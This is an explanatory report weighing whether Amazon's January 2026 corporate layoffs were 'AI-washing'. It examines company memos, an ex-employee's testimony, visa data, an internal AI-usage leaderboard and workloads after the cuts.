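# AI-washing accusations over Amazon's January 2026 layoffs

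## The job cuts and what "AI-washing" means

On 28 January 2026, Amazon announced that it would cut about 16,000 office jobs worldwide, three months after announcing 14,000 other cuts. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told employees in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce their numbers over the next few years, and many people assumed that AI had caused the January cuts, according to an Associated Press story in Carrier Management. Others suspected Amazon, and several companies that cut jobs in the same weeks, of "AI-washing". Applied to layoffs, the term means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons, such as earlier overhiring or a need to save money.

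The accusation of AI-washing doesn't fit Amazon well, because Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, did not mention AI in the memo that announced the January cuts, and the company denied that AI was behind most of them. Still, some of the suspicion came from inside the company. N. Lee Plumb, who lost his job as his team's head of "AI enablement", doubted that AI explained the layoffs. He said he had been one of the heaviest users of Kiro, the AI coding tool that Amazon launched in July 2025.

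It is hard to tell what drove the cuts, partly because a single layoff can have several causes. Suppose Amazon built up a team in 2021, found it too large by 2023, expected AI tools to shrink it further by 2027, and in 2026 wanted the money for computer chips. If the company then closes the team, all of those facts bear on the decision, and a manager could truthfully cite any one of them. Many teams drew up their own plans, so the 16,000 job cuts need not share a cause. Outsiders also have limited information. They see what Amazon tells the public and what it files with governments and investors, and they hear from employees who mostly had no part in the decision.

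### The size and timing of the cuts

The January 2026 layoffs were Amazon's fourth large round in a little over three years. In January 2023 Jassy told staff that the company would eliminate just over 18,000 roles, including cuts begun the previous November. Most were in the stores business and human resources. In March 2023 he added about 9,000 more, mainly in cloud computing, human resources, advertising and the video-streaming service Twitch, bringing the total to 27,000.

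Amazon announced no further cuts on that scale until 28 October 2025, when it said it would eliminate about 14,000 corporate roles. The 16,000 cuts announced on 28 January 2026 were part of the same reorganization. In a memo Amazon published that day, Galetti explained that many teams had finalized their changes in October, while others had only just finished. The two rounds total 30,000 jobs, the largest workforce reduction in the company's history, Soper and Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*. By July 2026, Stanciuc (2026) had added these to the earlier 27,000 in *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left*. That sum is correct, but it combines two episodes that were more than two years apart and may have had different causes.

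Galetti also wrote in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan". Amazon has gone on cutting since then, in smaller rounds where it has given a size:

- In July 2026 the company confirmed cuts in its artificial general intelligence organization, the unit that builds its large AI models, and would not give a number, according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*.
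- In October it cut fewer than 1,000 white-collar jobs, mainly in the stores division, as Sinkewicz (2026), in *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*, reported.
- At the start of December it confirmed another round of fewer than 1,000, across Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources, as described by Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*. The stores team lost about 300 roles, according to James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*.

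The 16,000 jobs cut in January equaled about 1% of Amazon's workforce of about 1.57 million, most of whom work in warehouses and distribution centers. The better comparison is with Amazon's corporate workforce, meaning its office employees, excluding warehouse and delivery workers. Fortune (2025) put that group at about 350,000 when it reported the October cuts. The January round equaled 4.6% of that number and the October round 4%, for a total of 8.6%, which Hallam (2026), in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*, rounded up to almost 10%.

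These percentages are less precise than they look. Soper and Bishop traced the 350,000 figure to early 2023, when Amazon last published one. The company has hired and fired since then, so outsiders can't say exactly what share of its office staff it cut.

### The store closures are a separate matter

The day before the January announcement, Amazon said it would close its Amazon Fresh and Amazon Go grocery stores. About 5,000 retail workers lost their jobs in the closures, the Associated Press calculated from WARN notices that Amazon had sent to officials in California, Maryland and Washington. US employers must file these notices before a mass layoff under federal or state law. They are named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which requires 60 days' notice.

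In one of these notices, sent on 28 January, the date of Galetti's memo, Amazon (2026) told Virginia that it would close five sites employing 691 people. Of those, 508 were retail store associates and 159 were food production associates. Nearly all the rest were store managers. The store closures explain these job cuts without any theory about AI and office work.

Some press totals combine the two groups. The Associated Press got "well over 30,000" by adding the store workers to the two corporate rounds. The figures relevant to whether AI took office jobs are 16,000 and 30,000, which exclude the 5,000 store workers.

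### How "AI-washing" came to be about layoffs

The term "AI washing" was first used to criticize how companies marketed their products. It is modeled on "greenwashing", a 1980s term for marketing that makes a company look kinder to the environment than it is. Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, was using "AI washing" by July 2017, when it accused software vendors of "applying the AI label a little too indiscriminately". More than 1,000 vendors were by then describing themselves as AI companies or claiming to have AI in their products, and Gartner worried that buyers could no longer tell them apart. Some accounts mistakenly date the term to 2019 and credit the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University.

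Regulators adopted the term in much the same sense. In March 2024 the SEC (2024), which polices US financial markets, announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. Delphia had told clients and the public that it fed client data into machine-learning systems to pick investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. The two firms paid a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

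*Did AI take your job, or was your employer 'AI-Washing'?* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from the week of Amazon's announcement, reports that people had mostly used the term for companies that claimed to use AI when they did not. In the newer use, it also applied to companies that gave AI as the reason for layoffs when the reasons were more complicated. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) defines the term more bluntly as the false attribution of downsizing to AI.

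Both uses involve a company exaggerating what AI does for it, usually with investors in mind, but they require very different proof. The SEC could check whether Delphia had the software it advertised. An accusation of AI-washing over layoffs concerns motive, and settling it would require knowing what the company would have done if AI had not existed, which no filing contains. The best anyone can do is set out the possible explanations, work out what evidence each would leave, and look for it.

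### Four explanations

The replacement explanation is that AI already does the work of the people who were cut, which is what most people have in mind when they hear that AI took someone's job. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, described the idea on an earnings call in January 2026, saying that projects which used to need big teams could "now be accomplished by a single very talented person". Meta's own layoffs that year had so far fallen mostly on its virtual-reality and metaverse divisions, so a company's claims about productivity can have little to do with which jobs it cuts. If replacement accounts for Amazon's cuts, capable tools should have been in daily use before January 2026, and the losses should be heaviest in AI-exposed occupations, meaning jobs with many tasks that current AI systems can perform or speed up. The work should also still be getting done after the cuts,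 without new hires or longer hours for the remaining staff.

In cases of anticipation, a company cuts jobs before its AI tools are ready because it expects them to raise productivity later. Hewlett-Packard is a clear case. Its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told investors in November 2025 that he saw a large opportunity to embed AI in the company, and that doing so would lead to as many as 6,000 job cuts in the coming years. Signs of anticipation include executives describing AI's benefits in the future tense and tools still being on trial when the layoffs happen. Later evidence matters too, because if the gains don't arrive, the company has to hire again, let work slip, or give more work to the remaining employees.

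In reallocation, a company cuts payroll to pay for AI chips, data centers and specialists, whether or not AI can do any of the departing employees' work. Pinterest gave this reason in January 2026, when it cut up to 15% of its staff and told regulators that it was "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams". Most analysts think Amazon's cuts are of this kind, according to the New York Times article. Evidence of reallocation would include accounts that show capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centers and chips) rising while the company trims its wage bill, together with continued hiring for AI work. The choice of whom to lay off is also evidence. The travel company Expedia gave a reason much like Pinterest's, yet the 162 technology workers it cut in Seattle included machine-learning scientists, which is odd for a company moving resources toward AI.

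Correction means that the company hired too many people during the pandemic, added layers of management to supervise them, and is now reversing both, for reasons that don't depend on AI. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, and its finance chief spoke of reducing layers without mentioning AI, according to a commentator quoted by Quartz. If correction explains a company's cuts, they should follow a hiring surge some years earlier and fall on managers and the units that had grown fastest. Similar cuts made when AI could not have been the reason would also support this explanation. Amazon made such cuts in 2022–23, starting in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Jassy attributed them to an uncertain economy and several years of rapid hiring.

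These explanations can overlap, and some of the evidence fits more than one of them. Rising spending on data centers is expected under reallocation, but a company that had overhired would also cut staff during an investment boom. Cuts to middle management suggest correction, but a firm that expected AI to take over coordination and reporting might start there too. Replacement is the easiest of the four to test because it requires the most specific evidence.

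### Whether cutting in advance counts as AI-washing

Nearly everyone would call it AI-washing if a company credited AI for what was really a correction, but nobody would use the term if AI had taken over the work. Reallocation is a little harder to classify because AI is then a true reason for the cuts, and the company's statement misleads only if listeners conclude that software now does the jobs.

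The main disagreement is over job cuts made in anticipation of AI. In a January 2026 report quoted in the New York Times article, the research firm Forrester defined AI-washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future A.I. implementation". It argued that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs have no mature, vetted applications ready to fill the roles. Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, similarly said that companies say they expect to introduce AI that will take over the jobs, but "it hasn't happened yet". The commentator in Quartz called cutting jobs based on speculative future capabilities "a very different proposition from genuine operational transformation".

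Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used a different test in February 2026. In remarks reported by Rogelberg (2026), he described AI-washing as blaming AI for "layoffs that they would otherwise do", and contrasted it with real displacement. Altman sells AI and benefits if it seems powerful, but his definition is useful because it depends on what would have happened without AI. A company that cuts 6,000 jobs only because it expects AI to make them unnecessary would not otherwise have cut them. By that test, AI caused the layoffs through the company's forecast, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

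Much of this dispute comes from confusing two questions: whether the expectation of AI changed the decision, and whether the company was honest about how far along the technology was. An employer that openly says it is cutting jobs before AI can do the work is taking a risk, perhaps an unwise one, but is not deceiving anyone about it. An employer misleads its investors and staff if it claims the work is already automated, or if it uses the forecast to justify cuts it had decided on anyway. Forrester's definition covers only this last case if one emphasizes "financially motivated", and almost every early cut if one does not.

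The distinction matters more for Amazon than for most companies because Jassy's June 2025 message was a forecast. If that forecast shaped the plans teams made over the following months, AI contributed to the January cuts even where no software had taken over anyone's work.

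## What Amazon said about its reasons

In a memo to employees on 17 June 2025, seven months before the January cuts, Jassy wrote that some existing jobs would need fewer people and other kinds of work would need more. He said the net effect was hard to predict, but he expected AI to reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years", according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*.

In the memo, Jassy expected savings from software that Amazon mostly had not built yet. He counted about 1,000 generative AI services and applications that Amazon had built or was building, a small fraction of what he had in mind, according to CBS News' *Amazon CEO says AI agents will soon reduce company's corporate workforce*. He wrote that many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, "have yet to be built".

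### The reasons given in October and January

Galetti announced the 14,000 cuts on 28 October 2025 in a memo that Amazon published. She first cited a note Jassy had posted in 2024 about running Amazon like "the world's largest startup". She wrote that the new cuts continued that work by removing layers and bureaucracy and shifting resources to the company's "biggest bets". She mentioned AI only near the end, when explaining why a company with strong results would cut jobs. She called AI "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet" and wrote that it was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership".

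In this argument, AI matters because it speeds up the competition while layers of management slow a company down. The argument holds even if software hasn't replaced anyone at Amazon, and it doesn't depend on future savings from AI. It is closest to correction, except that AI is the reason to make the correction quickly.

On an earnings call two days later, Jassy said the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", as quoted in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI*. "It's culture," he went on, explaining that years of fast growth had left Amazon with more people and more layers. Extra layers, he said, can weaken the ownership of the employees who do the actual work and who should be making most of the "two-way-door decisions", Amazon's term for choices that are easy to reverse. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy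 Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, took him to mean that the people who lost their jobs were a poor cultural fit, but the rest of his answer was about structure.

On the same call, Jassy still made Galetti's argument, saying that a technological transformation made it important to be lean and flat. The memo and the call are consistent if "AI-driven" means that AI was doing the work, but not if it means that AI had any influence on the decision.

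In her memo of 28 January 2026, which Amazon also published, Galetti repeated the language about layers, ownership and bureaucracy but did not mention AI. The closest she came was a remark about "a world that's changing faster than ever". Amazon then told the Associated Press by email that AI was "not the reason behind the vast majority of these reductions", according to the story in Carrier Management.

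Strictly defined, AI-washing requires a company to credit AI for its layoffs, and Amazon did not do so in January. The charge has slightly more support in October, when Galetti did use AI to justify a leaner company, and the two rounds are hard to separate. Bloomberg's *Amazon Gears Up to Ax Thousands More Corporate Employees* (2026) cited people briefed on the plans who said Amazon had let managers choose between cutting in October and waiting until the new year. If the two rounds were one program, the reasons Galetti gave in October may also apply to January, and her later silence about AI is weaker evidence against the charge than it seems.

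Even so, the October memo is weak evidence for an accusation of AI-washing. Galetti gave AI as a reason to remove layers, which is a much weaker claim than saying AI had made 14,000 people unnecessary. Jassy then rejected the stronger claim when speaking to investors, the audience a company would most want to impress with savings from AI.

### What "vast majority" leaves open

Amazon said in an emailed statement that AI was not the reason for the "vast majority" of the cuts. It did not rule out AI as the reason for the rest, and it gave no figure for them. AI could account for 800 of the 16,000 jobs if "vast majority" means 95%, or 3,200 if it means 80%.

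The phrase "the reason" is even more open to interpretation. A manager ordered to shrink a team of twelve might cut the two analysts whose reports an AI tool can now draft. The order would be the reason for the cuts, even though the manager chose those analysts because of AI. Amazon could truthfully leave both positions out of its count of jobs cut because of AI. It could also leave out any jobs it cut to save money for data centers, since no software had taken over that work.

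If the statement is true, replacement does not explain most of the cuts. Correction and reallocation are still possible, and so is a good deal of anticipation, depending on how Amazon classified jobs it expected AI to make unnecessary later. The company has also had to address the matter more formally in New York, where the state asks employers about automation on its layoff form.

### How the AI label stuck

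Jassy's June 2025 memo did the most to make people link the January cuts to AI. The Associated Press quoted his forecast right after mentioning the 16,000 layoffs, then grouped Amazon with Expedia, Pinterest and Dow as companies that had "tied workforce changes to AI". Amazon had done so in June, but a reader could easily think the phrase described the January announcement. Amazon's denial appeared a few paragraphs later.

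Other outlets connected the layoffs to AI themselves. CSP Daily News' *Amazon to cut an additional 16K jobs*, written for the convenience-store trade, described Amazon as working to "streamline operations via AI". Fox Business' headline, *Amazon to cut 16,000 roles as it looks to invest in AI*, is easier to defend because it concerns Amazon's investments and makes no claim about what software could do.

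The investor site Rallies made the clearest error in an item titled *Amazon Cuts 16,000 Corporate and 5,000 Retail Roles Citing AI Efficiency Gains*. The text also said that Jassy had cited those gains. In June 2025 he had predicted that they would shrink the workforce over several years, but in October he had denied that AI was driving the cuts. The headline also applied the AI explanation to the 5,000 workers in the grocery stores that Amazon was closing.

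Bloomberg's first-day report, *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026), was careful, presenting Amazon as the latest of several companies to target managers. But coverage of Amazon's layoffs still cites the June memo. Eighteen months after Jassy wrote it, EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) quoted it when reporting on the December 2026 layoffs, while noting that Amazon had not said AI directly caused the cuts.

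The claim that Amazon had cited AI efficiency gains came from the news coverage rather than from Amazon. Readers who doubted that the gains were real may have been right, and they would naturally conclude from the coverage that the company was AI-washing. Jassy, the chief executive, bears some responsibility for the confusion. He had predicted that AI would shrink Amazon's workforce, and he should have expected people to connect that prediction with the 30,000 office jobs the company cut within eight months.

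### Companies that did credit AI

Several other employers explained job cuts in the same week, and the Associated Press set their reasons alongside Amazon's.

| Company | Jobs cut | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | Up to 15% of staff | An "AI-forward strategy" that included hiring people skilled in AI |
| Dow | 4,500 | A plan "utilizing AI and automation" to raise productivity and shareholder returns |
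| Expedia | 162 technology workers in Seattle | A message similar to Pinterest's |
| Home Depot | 800 headquarters roles | "Speed, agility" and serving customers and front-line staff; not AI or automation |
| Peloton | 11% of staff | Lower operating expenses |
| Amazon | 16,000 | Fewer layers, more ownership, less bureaucracy; AI not the reason for the "vast majority" |

Skeptics can test the claims Pinterest and Dow made. Pinterest said it was moving money and positions toward AI, so they can check whether it later hired the specialists it described. Dow, a chemicals manufacturer, came closest to saying that technology would do the work. But Dow's wording covers ordinary automation as well as AI, and factories have been automating for decades, so Dow could carry out the plan in full with AI playing only a small part. Expedia is an awkward case because the workers it cut included machine-learning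 scientists.

Amazon's explanation is much closer to Home Depot's than to any of these. Both companies denied that AI was the cause and talked about speed. But George Lane, Home Depot's spokesman, denied it for all 800 jobs, while Amazon denied it only for the "vast majority" of its cuts. Even if "vast majority" means 95%, the remaining cuts could number as many as Home Depot's 800.

### The suspicion that Amazon was playing AI down

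Some people suspect the reverse of AI-washing, that Amazon talked about culture because the real reasons would have sounded worse. Amazon had a motive to play down AI, because it was pressing employees to adopt AI tools and they would have less reason to cooperate if they thought colleagues had just lost their jobs because of them. Jassy also seemed to leave himself room to change his answer later when he said "not right now, at least."

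But Amazon probably wouldn't have published the June memo if it wanted to hide the connection. Jassy's note about cutting management layers dates from 2024, before he made his forecast about AI and jobs, so Amazon didn't invent that campaign to explain these layoffs.

Some employees said Amazon increasingly asked them to rely on AI tools to make up for lost headcount, according to *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (2026) by OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster. Managers would make that request whether they had planned the cuts around AI or had cut for other reasons and still needed the work done. OPB found little evidence that AI was replacing jobs outright.

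The suspicion about money is stronger. Experts told OPB that Amazon and other large technology companies were making repeated layoffs to free up capital for data centers. Jassy was right to call the decision "not really financially driven" if he meant that Amazon was not short of money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the January cuts that the company's quarterly profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion. But he may have meant that money had no part in the decision, and Galetti's memo from two days earlier is evidence against that, because it listed shifting resources to the company's biggest bets among the aims of the cuts. A very profitable company can still prefer to spend money on chips rather than salaries, and Amazon's accounts are better evidence of whether it did than anything its executives said.

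Since January those executives have mostly talked about what AI lets employees do:

- In June 2026 Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, explained why the company was hiring 11,000 interns and junior staff that year. They arrive with "an energy and excitement", he said in an interview covered by Hale (2026), in *They come in with an energy and excitement*. Garman had earlier called replacing young employees with AI "one of the dumbest ideas", as Rogelberg, in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI*, reported.
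- In August Galetti (2026), in *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, described writing 100,000 lines of code with AI and presented Amazon's tools as suitable for employees with no technical background.
- In September Jassy spoke at Harvard Business School, where AI competition in the labor market was among his subjects, according to Pazzanese (2026), in *Dumbest question is the one you never ask, says Amazon CEO*.

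Hiring junior staff is compatible with Jassy's June forecast. He had predicted a smaller corporate workforce overall, with more people in some kinds of jobs, and a company can recruit thousands of graduates while its total headcount falls. Garman's remarks are harder to reconcile with the idea that Amazon already considered AI a substitute for its least experienced workers, although he had a recruiting drive to promote.

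### The later cuts and "not our plan"

Galetti wrote in January that Amazon did not plan "a new rhythm" of broad reductions, but that every team would keep making adjustments. CRN took her statement as official word that no large rounds would follow in the coming months. Her statement expressed an intention and covered only "broad" reductions.

In July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence unit. A spokesperson told Millward that Amazon was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" and still counted large AI models among its most important work. The unit built Amazon's AI, so this explanation describes a choice between AI projects rather than the layers of management that Amazon had blamed in January.

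At the end of August, Amazon laid off 121 office and warehouse workers in Washington state. The largest group was 49 employees in one Bellevue building, ranging from entry-level software engineers to a vice president in the legal department, according to *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026).

Two rounds followed in October. The first was in the stores division, during one of Amazon's big sales events, and a spokesperson said the new structure "will better enable us to deliver on our priorities". Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) called it the latest in a series of small reductions since January. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the affected teams included customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering. Three weeks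 later Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices and services, mostly in software development. According to *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (Quasim, 2026), the company said it wanted to operate more efficiently and match the workforce to its product plans.

The December cuts came during Amazon's annual cloud conference in Las Vegas, according to Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026). Amazon spokesman Brad Glasser explained them with almost the same sentence about structure and priorities that the company had used in October. He also said Amazon was always looking at its team structures so that it could "move fast", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). A separate notice of 95 layoffs in Washington state, filed in November, caused some confusion, but Amazon said those jobs were part of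 cuts it had already announced.

Taken literally, Galetti's statement has held up. The two largest of these rounds, in early October and December, each cut fewer than 1,000 jobs, or less than 0.3% of the corporate workforce. Excluding the July cuts, for which Amazon has not published a number, the rounds described here total fewer than 2,400 jobs, compared with 16,000 in January. Employees in the stores division might still see a rhythm, because Amazon cut jobs there twice in eight weeks.

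Amazon's reasons also became less specific over the year. Outsiders can check a claim about too many layers by seeing whether managers were the ones who left, but almost any layoff could be described as a change of structure that helps a company deliver on its priorities. Amazon gave AI as a reason in none of its later explanations, so the charge of AI-washing fits them no better than it fits the January memo, but it didn't rule AI out either. The October cuts included jobs in customer service and software development, and Goldman Sachs had said in January that some effects of AI might already be felt in fields including those two.

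## N. Lee Plumb's account and other testimony from inside

Plumb had worked at Amazon for eight years when he lost his job in the January 2026 layoffs. Days later, the Associated Press opened a report on AI and job cuts with his story, and The Business Journal (2026) ran the report on 2 February. He had been head of "AI enablement" for his team, a title that usually means helping colleagues adopt AI tools. He said he had used Kiro to "solve massive problems" in Amazon's compensation system, and that only five people in the company used it more or had reached more milestones with it.

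Some later articles overstated his role. IBTimes UK's *Employees Speak Out* called him Amazon's head of AI enablement and one of its top five Kiro users, though by his own count he ranked sixth at best. The American Bazaar, a news site for Indian Americans, also gave him the company-wide title. The inflated title makes his testimony look stronger than it is. Someone who led AI adoption for all of Amazon might know how executives expected it to change staffing, while a specialist on one team would mostly know about that team.

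Plumb suggested a motive for AI-washing. He told the Associated Press that AI "has to drive a return on investment" and that a company that cuts staff appears efficient and attracts capital. Such a company could "potentially have just been bloated in the first place", he said, and could then credit AI for the cuts and have "a value story" to tell. He did not claim to know that Amazon had done this.

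He hypothesizes that a company is making a correction and presenting it as replacement by AI. He nearly agrees with Jassy about the correction, since Jassy had in October blamed extra people and layers. The claim that the company presents it as replacement fits Amazon poorly, given its denial.

### What his layoff can prove

Carrier Management reported that Plumb was sure he had not lost his job for failing to get on board with Amazon's AI plans. If his account of his Kiro use is right, that is hard to dispute. His case is only weak evidence against the broader idea that Amazon used the layoffs to remove people who resisted AI, because Amazon could have favored heavy users on average and still lost some of them when it closed whole teams. Checking this would require usage figures for everyone who left and everyone who stayed, which only Amazon has.

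IBTimes UK drew a much larger conclusion, arguing that if AI were replacing workers, Plumb "should have been safe". But being good with a tool doesn't make a person's job necessary. Suppose six people maintain a payroll program, and a coding tool lets each of them do a fifth more work. Five people can now do the work of six. The company might cut the one who uses the tool most because his salary is the highest or his project has just ended. AI would then have eliminated his job without taking over all of anyone's work.

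Plumb's specialty weakens the inference further. A team needs someone to promote AI tools while its members are learning to use them, and may not need that person once they have learned. Nothing in his account shows that this happened to him. But he described only his own work and the reports managers received about AI use, and did not say he had seen how Amazon chose whom to cut.

IBTimes UK also wrote that Plumb said his projects were still active and that fewer people now had to complete them. This would be useful evidence against the claim that AI replaced the workers, but none of the article's quotes from him support the attribution, and the Associated Press story includes nothing similar. The IBTimes UK article also described hiring freezes and unfilled vacancies, but didn't name any employee who had seen them.

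The people who planned the cuts would know more, and a little of their planning leaked. The day before the announcement, some employees received a calendar invitation, apparently sent too early, that alluded to the cuts and mentioned "Project Dawn". Soper and Bishop report that Business Insider identified Project Dawn as an internal efficiency initiative. The name suggests that the January round was centrally coordinated, but a company could pursue "efficiency" for any of the four reasons.

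### Plumb's campaign and the visa explanation

Plumb was also running for Congress as a Republican in the Houston area. He had filed his *Statement of Candidacy* (2025) with the Federal Election Commission on 23 April 2025, nine months before the layoff. His platform centered on stopping technology companies from using work visas to "replace American workers with cheaper foreign labor".

He held these views before Amazon let him go. In survey answers published by November 2025 in Ballotpedia's *Texas' 2nd Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Republican primary)*, he wrote of "quiet displacement" and blamed "foreign labor programs", among other things. So he didn't invent the complaint to explain losing his job. But he already had a public theory of why Americans lose jobs like his, and that theory is more persuasive if AI is not the cause.

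Despite the national attention, Plumb finished last of four candidates in the primary on 3 March 2026, with 1,104 votes, or 1.7%, according to Branch Politics' *Texas US Representative, District 2, Republican Primary*. State representative Steve Toth beat the incumbent, Dan Crenshaw, by 55.8% to 40.7%.

Plumb's platform implies a fifth explanation, that Amazon replaced American employees with cheaper foreign ones. The main visa in this dispute is the H-1B, which lets US employers hire foreign professionals for specialized jobs. On a podcast covered by The American Bazaar, Plumb said that his team at Amazon had gone from 95% American to having him as its only American within five or six years. He called the observation anecdotal and proposed a two-year pause on some work visas.

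This explanation conflicts with his remark about bloat. A company that replaces workers with cheaper labor still needs their work done, while a bloated company can cut jobs and leave the work undone. Amazon could have done both in different teams, but not with the same job.

Amazon hires many people on H-1B visas. In September 2025 the two senior members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley and Durbin (2025), wrote to Jassy that the company had won approval for at least 10,044 H-1B workers in fiscal 2025, more than any other employer. They asked whether Amazon had displaced any American employees with H-1B workers and whether it gave both groups the same pay and benefits for the same qualifications.

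The National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates in FY 2025* (2025) gives a much lower figure of 4,644, also the highest of any employer. It counts only approvals for initial employment, which, according to the Pew Research Center, cover applicants who don't already have H-1B approval. The senators' total probably includes renewals for existing Amazon employees, so the smaller number is the better guide to new hiring.

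Even if all 4,644 of those approvals had put foreign workers into the jobs of people Amazon laid off, they would account for less than a sixth of the 30,000 office jobs cut in October and January. This rough ceiling excludes visa holders hired in earlier years, contractors, and work that Amazon moved to offices abroad, but it suggests that new H-1B hiring was too small to explain most of the cuts.

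Other evidence for the visa explanation is thin:

- In September 2026 a post on X contrasted layoffs in Washington state with 20,007 labor condition applications, the forms that employers file with the Labor Department before petitioning for H-1B workers. The state layoff notice does not give anyone's immigration status or connect the cuts to visa hiring, as Chowdhury (2026), in *Amazon layoffs hit Washington*, pointed out. The post put the median wage on the forms at $142,800, which says nothing about savings without the pay of Americans in the same jobs.
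- Self-described Amazon employees alleged on Reddit that the layoffs had spared visa holders, according to PPC Land's *Amazon layoffs spark H-1B visa controversy as employees allege bias*. Anonymous posts can't establish this, and an employee would see only a small part of a cut this large.
- Amazon was also expected to cut thousands of jobs in India, with Chennai hit hard, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Job Cuts Starting Today* (2026). A company that simply wanted cheaper foreign labor would have less reason to cut there, although it could still be replacing Americans in the United States.

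The foundation reads the visa data differently. Its *AI and H-1B Visas* (2026) found that more than 80% of the applications certified for new H-1B workers at Amazon, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Apple were for occupations connected to AI, and concluded that the companies were hiring to excel in AI. That would fit reallocation. But software developers made up 60% of the applications, so "connected to AI" must be a broad category, which could include a developer working on Amazon's checkout page. The figures don't show whether Amazon was building AI teams or filling the kinds of jobs it had just cut.

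### How Amazon pressed employees to use AI

Plumb's description of pressure to use AI is much better supported than his theory about the layoffs. He said of the AI tools that "if you weren't using them, your manager would get a report", and that the manager would then raise it with the employee. In his June 2025 memo, Jassy told staff to experiment with AI whenever they could and to work out "how to get more done with scrappier teams". Amazon set a target of having more than 80% of its developers use AI every week, according to the Miami Herald.

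An internal leaderboard called KiroRank also ranked employees by how many tokens they used (tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process). It rewarded them with badges, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026). In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that some employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but several suspected that managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will naturally use a resource more if their employer says they will succeed by doing so.

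Amazon closed the leaderboard on 29 May. Heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told employees it had started with "good intentions" but had raised costs because people inflated their usage. He asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Amazon told the Financial Times that the dashboard had never been an official or approved tool, but an internal announcement said it had achieved its goal of encouraging adoption. Both statements could be true if some employees built the leaderboard and their managers were happy to let it run.

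The figure behind Plumb's claim to have been near the top may have come from KiroRank or something like it, and the "milestones" he mentioned resemble its badges. There is no sign that he padded his usage, but a high rank of this kind measures how much someone used the tool, and a person could earn one without producing anything of value.

The episode also suggests that Amazon did not know in January how much work AI could take over. If it had cut jobs because AI was already doing the work, it would have needed a way to measure the work AI completed. KiroRank was still counting tokens four months after the January cuts. Amazon did not replace it with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships, until KiroRank closed. The evidence is weak, because Amazon may have had better measures all along.

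The pressure on employees to use AI tools is consistent with Amazon expecting AI to shrink its workforce in a few years, because it would first have to get employees using the tools. But Amazon also sells AI tools, and would want its staff to use them even if it planned no layoffs.

### Heavier workloads for those who stayed

In July 2026, many employees who had kept their jobs reported rising workloads and worse work-life balance, according to Stanciuc, who drew on CNBC reporting. If AI had taken over the work of the people who left, the remaining employees should not have had to work much harder.

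A software engineer told the Guardian that her team was "expected to do twice as much work because of AI tools", according to eWeek's *Amazon Workers Warn Rapid AI Push Risks Jobs, Climate, and Democratic Norms*. She said the tools did not make up the difference. Engineers had earlier told the New York Times that they had to use AI while meeting tighter deadlines, and that their jobs were starting to resemble warehouse work, according to Landymore's *Amazon Programmers Say What Happened After Turn to AI Was Dark*.

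Some of the discontent reached the public through Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a worker advocacy group. More than 1,000 employees signed its *AI Open Letter*, asking Jassy and his senior team to roll out AI more responsibly. The group later said the January layoffs had damaged morale, and quoted anonymous employees who no longer saw a long-term future at Amazon. People who speak through a campaign are likely to be unhappier than their colleagues, so these accounts don't show how common the complaints are.

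Business Insider found more varied opinions when it interviewed 12 current and former employees. One engineer, Andrew Z. Chen, said he could no longer imagine a workday without AI tools, according to Shopifreaks' *Business Insider interviewed 12 Amazon employees* (2026). A former product manager in Los Angeles attributed adoption largely to "fear of irrelevance". Chen's experience is compatible with the complaints about workload, because an engineer who saves several hours a week with AI can still end up busier if his manager assigns him a departed colleague's projects.

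The workload reports weaken the case for AI replacement as the main explanation, but they also weaken the case for correction. If Amazon had only removed surplus staff and unnecessary layers, as Jassy said and Plumb suspected, the remaining employees should not have inherited much essential work. Correction could still explain much of the reduction if Amazon cut too deeply, or if reorganizing temporarily created the extra work.

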